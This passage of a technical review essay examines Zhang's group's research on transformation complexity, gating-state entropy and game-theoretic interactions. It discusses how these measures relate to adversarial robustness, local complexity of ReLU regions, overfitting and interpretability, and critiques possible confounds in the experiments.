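Ren and colleagues measured robustness to attacks as the size (L2 norm) of the smallest change to an input that achieves a fixed effect. They trained six networks of each type for every value of λ and attacked them with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps in the most damaging direction. Attacks on networks with lower complexity usually needed larger changes to the input.

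The fixed effect required of the attacks is a possible confound. A network assigns each class a raw score, or logit, and misclassifies an image when a wrong class has a higher logit than the correct one. The attacks in this experiment had to continue until the wrong class's logit was about 40 higher, which means the network considered the wrong class more than 10¹⁷ times as probable as the correct one.

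Shrinking the logits can raise measured robustness, the amount of change to the image needed to put the wrong class 40 ahead, without changing any decision. Suppose the correct class leads by 10, and each unit of change reduces the lead by 5. The network makes a mistake after 2 units, and the wrong class is 40 ahead after 10. If all the logits are halved, the correct class leads by 5 and each unit reduces the lead by 2.5. The mistake still comes after 2 units, but the wrong class is 40 ahead only after 18. Measured robustness has risen by 80%, although every decision and gating state is the same. Zhang's group does not report how λ affected the size of the logits. Measuring the change needed for the first misclassification would remove this confound. Smaller logits could also explain part of the fall in test loss, if the networks were overconfident.

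A separate experiment compares ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, without using the attack measure. Adversarially trained networks learn from attacked images and are known to be more robust. The table shows the estimated complexity in bits, first for the ordinary network and then for the adversarially trained one.

| Network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 3.845 → 2.979 | 6.079 → 4.485 | 6.671 → 6.573 |
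| ResNet-32 | 2.718 → 2.507 | 5.660 → 4.370 | 6.817 → 6.786 |
| ResNet-44 | 3.938 → 1.600 | 5.426 → 3.374 | 6.395 → 6.828 |
| LeNet | 7.624 → 5.358 | 7.417 → 1.216 | 10.966 → 10.949 |

Complexity was lower after adversarial training in 11 of the 12 comparisons, all except layer 3 of ResNet-44. On average, it fell by 2.1 bits in layers 1 and 2 but rose slightly in layer 3, where the LeNet value is at the estimator's ceiling. If robustness came from low complexity in the deeper layers, where the penalty acts, one would expect a clearer difference in layer 3.

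*Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (Piwek, Klukowski and Hu, 2023) found a similar effect. Piwek and colleagues trained small networks to separate two interlocking spirals in the plane and counted the straight pieces of the decision boundary, the line where the predicted class changes. The boundary had 377 pieces on average after ordinary training, 272 after training with random noise, and 259 after adversarial training. The total number of linear regions also fell, from 1,915 with ordinary training to 1,493 with noise and 1,241 with adversarial training. On an easier problem, however, noise training lowered the number of boundary pieces from 43 to 41 but raised the total number of regions from 190 to 216. A network can therefore have more regions without a more complicated decision boundary, and transformation complexity does not distinguish regions at the boundary from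 regions elsewhere. Piwek and colleagues tested robustness only against random noise, which is much easier to withstand than an adversarial attack.

Both studies show that robust training tends to simplify networks. Only the penalty experiment tests whether simplifying a network makes it robust, and that experiment depends on the margin of 40.

Ren and colleagues also tested whether an attack designed for one network would fool another, using a method from the group's earlier work. Attacks transferred from simple ResNets to complex ones, but did not transfer well in the other direction. The researchers conclude that simple networks encode common knowledge, shared by other networks trained on the same task. But a difference in robustness could produce the same pattern. If fooling a simple network takes a larger change to the input, that change will probably fool a more fragile complex network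 too, while the small change that fools the complex network will not fool the simple one. Comparing attacks of equal size would help separate the two explanations.

The knowledge-consistency test provides stronger evidence for shared knowledge. The group trained pairs of networks with the same architecture, data and λ but different starting weights, and tried to reconstruct the features of one from the features of the other. Pairs of simple networks had a larger share of their features in common. Zhang's group takes this as a sign that simple networks learn reliable features. However, two networks can also share a misleading feature, or agree because both have discarded most of the detail in the images, as two perfectly consistent networks would if their last layers recorded only the class label.

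### Entropy and the distance to a region boundary

Low entropy does not by itself make a network robust, because entropy depends on how inputs are divided among regions, not on how close they lie to the boundaries. For example, if a single gate receives the inputs −1 and 1 and switches at 0, the entropy is 1 bit and both inputs are 1 unit from the boundary. Moving the threshold to 0.9 leaves the entropy at 1 bit but puts one input only 0.1 from the boundary. Moving it to −1.1 reduces the entropy to zero, but one input is again only 0.1 away.

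Crossing a region boundary does not necessarily change the prediction, because the output of a ReLU network changes continuously there. An attack's success depends instead on the input's distance to the decision boundary. A linear classifier has zero transformation complexity, but its decision boundary can pass arbitrarily close to the data.

The penalty could still improve robustness through a side effect of its smooth gates. The sigmoid is steepest where a unit's input is zero, so the penalty acts most strongly on units that are about to switch. It pushes them toward their more common state, which should leave fewer inputs close to a region boundary. If so, the greater distance to the boundary would explain the robustness, and the fall in entropy would be a by-product. Measuring both distance and entropy in the penalized networks would test this.

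Humayun and colleagues measure the density of regions near the data directly. They take 50 points a small distance from an image, in 25 random directions and their opposites, and pass them through the network. At each layer they count the units that are on for some points and off for others. The local complexity is the sum of these counts over all layers. A high value means that many region boundaries pass close to the image.

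In their experiments, local complexity near the data typically fell, rose, and then fell again late in training. Robustness to attacks improved during this last fall, often long after test accuracy had leveled off. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 began to resist attacks after about 10,000 steps, and after 200,000 steps it was almost as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones. In exact plots of a small network, the boundaries between regions had moved away from the images and gathered around the decision boundary.

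These experiments count any misclassification under an attack of fixed size, so they avoid the margin of 40. But PGD can fail against networks with very large logits, where the slope of the loss almost vanishes. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, used AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, and still found that robustness emerged as local complexity fell.

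They trace the fall to massive activations, a few values in a network that grow far larger than the rest. The distance from a layer's input x to the boundary of a unit with weights w and bias b is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. If one entry of x is huge, this distance is large for every unit that gives the entry enough weight. When the researchers set the four largest activations of a small text model to zero, local complexity rose from 11.65 to 43.09, and the share of predictions that an attack left unchanged fell from 59.4% to 2.0%. Zeroing four random activations had almost no effect. But zeroing the largest four also reduced accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0%, so part of the lost stability may come from general damage to the model.

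Massive activations are also a case where low entropy and distance from region boundaries occur together. If the massive entry has the same sign for every input and outweighs everything else, it alone determines whether each unit is on. Every gate in the layer is then constant, so H(Σ_l) is zero, and every input lies far from the boundaries. This could produce the association that Ren and colleagues report, although they did not look for massive activations in their experiments.

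The most explicit theoretical link comes from *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, which defines local complexity as the average density of region boundaries over the data when the biases have a little random noise. Leaving out small correction terms, the paper proves that

TV ≤ (C_max / cL) · LC.

TV, the total variation, is the average steepness of the network's output around the data, and LC is the local complexity. L is the number of layers, c is a constant set by the noise, and C_max is the largest factor by which the layers after any given point can amplify a change. If C_max does not grow, fewer region boundaries near the data therefore mean a flatter function, which is harder to attack. In practice, C_max sometimes does grow. With standard starting weights on MNIST, total variation sometimes rose late in training even though local complexity fell and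 robustness improved. Total variation and local complexity fell together more clearly when the starting weights were larger than usual. Total variation also depends on the size of the logits, so doubling the last layer's weights doubles the total variation without changing any decision.

The late fall in local complexity is compatible with the late rise in H(Σ) that Ren and colleagues found in plain networks. If every image already has its own gating state, boundaries can move away from the images into the gaps between them without any two images sharing a state. In the earlier example, moving the threshold from 0.9 to 0 leaves the entropy at 1 bit but makes the distance to the nearest input ten times as large.

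The two groups may also have observed different stages of training, or networks that behave differently. Humayun and colleagues found that adding batch normalization, which rescales the inputs of each layer during training, prevented or greatly delayed the late gain in robustness. In a ResNet-18 with batch normalization trained on the full ImageNet dataset, local complexity rose throughout training. Residual networks normally include batch normalization, so local complexity may not fall late in training in many of the networks for which a complexity penalty would be most useful.

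## The paper's place in Zhang's research programme

Zhang's group has mostly studied overfitting and adversarial robustness using interactions, a concept from game theory that describes how parts of an input act together. In the 2022 paper, the group studied the same questions using gating states instead, then returned to interactions in its later papers on these questions.

### The group's aims

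Zhang writes in an older profile for the John Hopcroft Center (*Quanshi Zhang*) that he wants to turn the "black-box knowledge representation" of trained networks into a "hierarchical and semantically interpretable model". Accordingly, in his papers from 2017 and 2018 he looked for recognizable object parts inside image networks. He announced a more mathematical approach in the title of a column for the Chinese technology site Jiqizhixin, *神经网络的可解释性,从经验主义到数学建模* ("The interpretability of neural networks, from empiricism to mathematical modeling"). The column introduced a 2019 paper on language models that he wrote with Microsoft Research Asia.

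In their survey of the group's work, *Interpretability of Neural Networks Based on Game-theoretic Interactions*, Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2024) claim that interactions connect explanations of what a network has learned with explanations of how well it generalizes or withstands attacks. In *Towards the first principles of explaining DNNs*, Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2025) go further and ask whether interactions could explain deep neural networks from first principles, which they call an open problem.

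### Interactions and their order

An interaction is the effect that a set of input variables has on a network's output only when all of them are present. The variables are usually words or image patches, and researchers remove one by masking it, which means replacing it with a neutral value. If v(T) is the output when only the variables in T remain, the interaction of a set S is

I(S) = Σ_(T⊆S) (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T).

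The order of the interaction is |S|, the number of variables in the set.

Suppose a network scores the sentiment of the phrase "not bad". It gives 0 when both words are masked, −1 for "not" alone, −3 for "bad" alone and +2 for the whole phrase. The first-order interactions are −1 and −3. The second-order interaction is 2 − (−1) − (−3) + 0 = 6, the part of the score that depends on both words being present. The three interactions add up to 2, the score of the phrase.

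The group later added OR interactions, which take effect when at least one variable in the set is present. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a film review in which either "disappointing" or "uninspiring" is enough to signal a negative opinion. An algorithm divides the output between AND and OR interactions to minimise their total absolute size.

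The interactions add up to the network's output however the input is masked, which Zhang's group calls the universal matching property. Like the equation linking complexity and entanglement, this property is an identity. There are 2ⁿ ways to mask n variables and at least as many interactions to fit the outputs, so the match holds for any function, including a random one. Zhang's group nevertheless treats it as important evidence that interactions explain the network faithfully.

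The substantive claim is that only a few interactions matter. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, tested it on image classifiers, language models and a classifier of 3D shapes. On average, 10 to 79 of the 1,024 or 2,048 possible interactions per input had a noticeable effect, depending on the model. The 100 largest reproduced the outputs on all the masked inputs almost exactly (R² of about 0.997).

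### What the 2022 paper takes from the group's other work

Ren and colleagues' paper on transformation complexity does not use interactions, although Zhang's Shanghai Jiao Tong University homepage lists it alongside interaction papers. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2020) had already written about interactions of different orders in *Technical Note*, and the group had used them to study robustness in *Towards a Unified Game-Theoretic View of Adversarial Perturbations and Robustness* (2021). The 2021 paper reported that attacks mainly disturb high-order interactions and that adversarially trained networks owe their robustness to low-order ones. By 2022 the group therefore had two accounts of robustness, one based on interaction order and the other on the entropy of gating states.

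In their 2022 paper, Ren and colleagues borrow from three of the group's earlier papers. These include a 2019 paper by Liang and colleagues on knowledge consistency, which supplies the test of whether two networks share features. The measurements of robustness and of how well attacks transfer between networks follow a 2020 paper by Wang and colleagues. That paper is about interactions between parts of an adversarial perturbation, but Ren and colleagues use only its measurements.

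The third source, a 2021 paper by Liu and colleagues, supports interpreting the early fall in H(Σ) as the removal of noise. They found that the diversity of a network's features also decreases very early in training. The decrease coincided with the first stage of epoch-wise double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises and falls again during training.

An earlier version of the 2022 paper was titled *Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing the Complexity of Deep Models*. The narrower final title is more accurate, since the measures apply only to piecewise linear networks.

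### Overfitting as a matter of order

From 2024, the group described training as a change in the order of interactions. Junpeng Zhang and colleagues tracked seven types of network on six datasets of images, text and 3D shapes. Before training, medium-order interactions dominated. In the first phase, medium- and high-order interactions weakened and low-order ones grew. In the second phase, the networks learned interactions of increasing order, and the loss gap widened.

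The initial distribution is what chance would produce. Ten variables form 252 sets of five but only 10 sets of one, so random effects of equal size have the greatest total strength at the middle orders. The phases also match the loss gap partly by definition, because the researchers set the boundary between them at the epoch when the gap began to grow. But they did not choose which interactions were present at that point, and in most networks almost all of them were of the lowest orders.

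*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical explanation of why low-order interactions appear before higher-order ones. An interaction among k variables combines 2ᵏ outputs. If each output contains independent noise of variance σ², the noise in the interaction has variance 2ᵏσ². The best fit therefore relies on low-order interactions when the noise is large, and higher orders become worth fitting as the noise decreases. The proof models training as a gradual reduction of this noise. The resulting curves match real networks well, but the researchers take the final interactions from the trained network and choose the noise level at each epoch to give the best match. The theory therefore does not predict which interactions a network will learn or when.

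Zhang, Ren and Lou made the most direct measurement of how well interactions generalize. They split the training images of Tiny ImageNet into two halves and trained a VGG-16 network on each. They counted an interaction in the first network as generalizable if it also had a noticeable effect, with the same sign, in the second. More than 70% of the first-order effect generalized, but only 32.75% of the sixth-order effect did. Interactions that raised the score of the correct class also generalized better than those that lowered it (42.7% against 31.6%).

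The formula itself could cause some of the drop in similarity between the two networks' interactions as order increases. If the networks' outputs differ by small independent amounts, the resulting disturbance has 32 times as much variance in a sixth-order interaction as in a first-order one. The high-order interactions would then match less closely even if the networks had learned equally general patterns at every order.

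A test with mislabeled images avoids this problem because it makes the comparison within a single network. Junpeng Zhang and colleagues gave wrong labels to 0.17% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. The networks could only memorize the mislabeled images, and they used interactions of much higher order to classify them than to classify the others. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) adds that, during overfitting, high-order interactions develop on some training samples but not on others, and many of these interactions cancel each other out.

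*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes interactions that generalize from those that do not by their distribution across orders. Interactions that generalize are mostly of low order and become rarer as the order increases, while the others are concentrated in the medium orders, as in an untrained network.

Lower order does not necessarily make a network more accurate, however. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares small networks trained to favor low, medium or high orders. The high-order networks had almost no training loss but the largest gaps between training and test loss, while the low-order networks had almost no gap. Their final test accuracies were still close, because the low-order networks fitted the data less well.

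### Interaction order and the entropy of gating states

The two phases resemble the fall and rise of H(Σ) in plain stacked networks. In both accounts, early training removes the disorder of the random starting weights, and the network then becomes more complex. But the 2024 paper that introduced the phases does not cite the 2022 paper, so the comparison comes from outside the group.

The interpretations of the later stage also differ. In 2022 the group described the rise in H(Σ) as the learning of useful information, but its later papers associate rising order with overfitting. These views are partly compatible, because Junpeng Zhang and colleagues found that networks learn both general and overfitted features in the second phase, while test accuracy continues to improve.

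The patterns do not always occur in the same kinds of network. H(Σ) rose from the start in residual networks and in VGG-16 on two datasets. Interaction order fell and then rose in VGG-16 on other datasets and in BERT, a language model with skip connections. Nobody appears to have plotted both measures over a single training run, which would be the obvious test.

The two measures need not rise and fall together mathematically. The network 3·ReLU(x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₂) has an entropy of 2 bits if the inputs are spread evenly over the four quadrants. But each input contributes separately to the output, so every interaction is of first order.

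H(Σ) can also be zero when a network has an interaction between its input variables. For example, a network with the single unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) has zero H(Σ) on a dataset where x₁ and x₂ are always close to 1, because the unit is on for every sample. Masking either variable by setting it to 0 turns the unit off, so at (1, 1) the network has a second-order interaction of 0.5 and no first-order ones. Interactions depend on the network's response to masked samples, while H(Σ) is computed only from samples in the dataset, which may not include masked ones.

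### Which networks each method can describe

Transformation complexity requires a network that is linear once its gates are fixed. Most large language models do not meet this condition. Their activation functions are usually smooth, so they have no on/off states to record. Attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different words, also multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so even a language model with ReLUs would remain nonlinear after its gates were fixed. One could still compute the entropy of those gates, but it would no longer measure the variety of linear maps.

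Interactions are computed only from a model's outputs on masked inputs, so they apply to any architecture. Zhang, Ren and Lou computed them for language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using 100 sentences. The proportion of interactions shared between models was largest at the first and second orders. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports, from experiments it describes as preliminary, that more advanced language models share more interactions, while weaker ones have more idiosyncratic interactions that cancel each other out.

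This generality takes a lot of computation. Ten variables require 1,024 runs of the network for each input, and 25 would require more than 33 million. Researchers therefore choose about ten words or patches, and the result describes only those. Computing the interactions for 200 images takes about 205,000 runs, whereas estimating H(Σ) takes only 2,000. The experiments also need more access to the network than the definition implies, since the group usually masks images in an early layer and masks words by replacing their internal vectors.

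### An objection to explaining networks afterwards

Interactions are a post-hoc explanation, made after a network has been trained. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that inaccurate explanations of this kind are harmful in high-stakes decisions, and that people should use models they can understand directly. In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues called the use of such methods in medical decisions a false hope. Neither critique is specifically about interactions, but Qihan Ren and colleagues acknowledge both. They also concede that a simple model can match a network's outputs without using the same reasoning.

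They reply that interactions have four properties that make them faithful: few of them matter, they match the outputs on every masked input, the same ones recur in different samples, and each consistently favors the same class. The matching property does not answer the objection, because it holds for any function. Recurrence is better evidence. For a network that recognizes eyeglasses in photographs of faces, Zhang, Ren and Lou found that the 100 most common interactions covered 83.0% of the important ones in an average image, whereas a random 100 would have covered about a tenth.

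Recurring interactions show that the network responds consistently to certain combinations, but they do not show which internal steps produce the response. Gating states are better suited to identifying those steps because they are part of the computation. Zhang, Ren and Lou say that other representations are possible and that their explanation is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes.

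### Later use of the measure

Transformation complexity seems to have had little influence on later work. In their 2024 review of the group's theory, Qihan Ren and colleagues described more than 30 papers on interactions, covering robustness, the transfer of attacks and generalization, but did not mention the measure. Outside the group, even *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* does not cite the 2022 paper. The code for the 2022 paper is still public on the page of the group's Lab for Interpretability and Theory-Driven Deep Learning, next to the code for the group's work on interactions.
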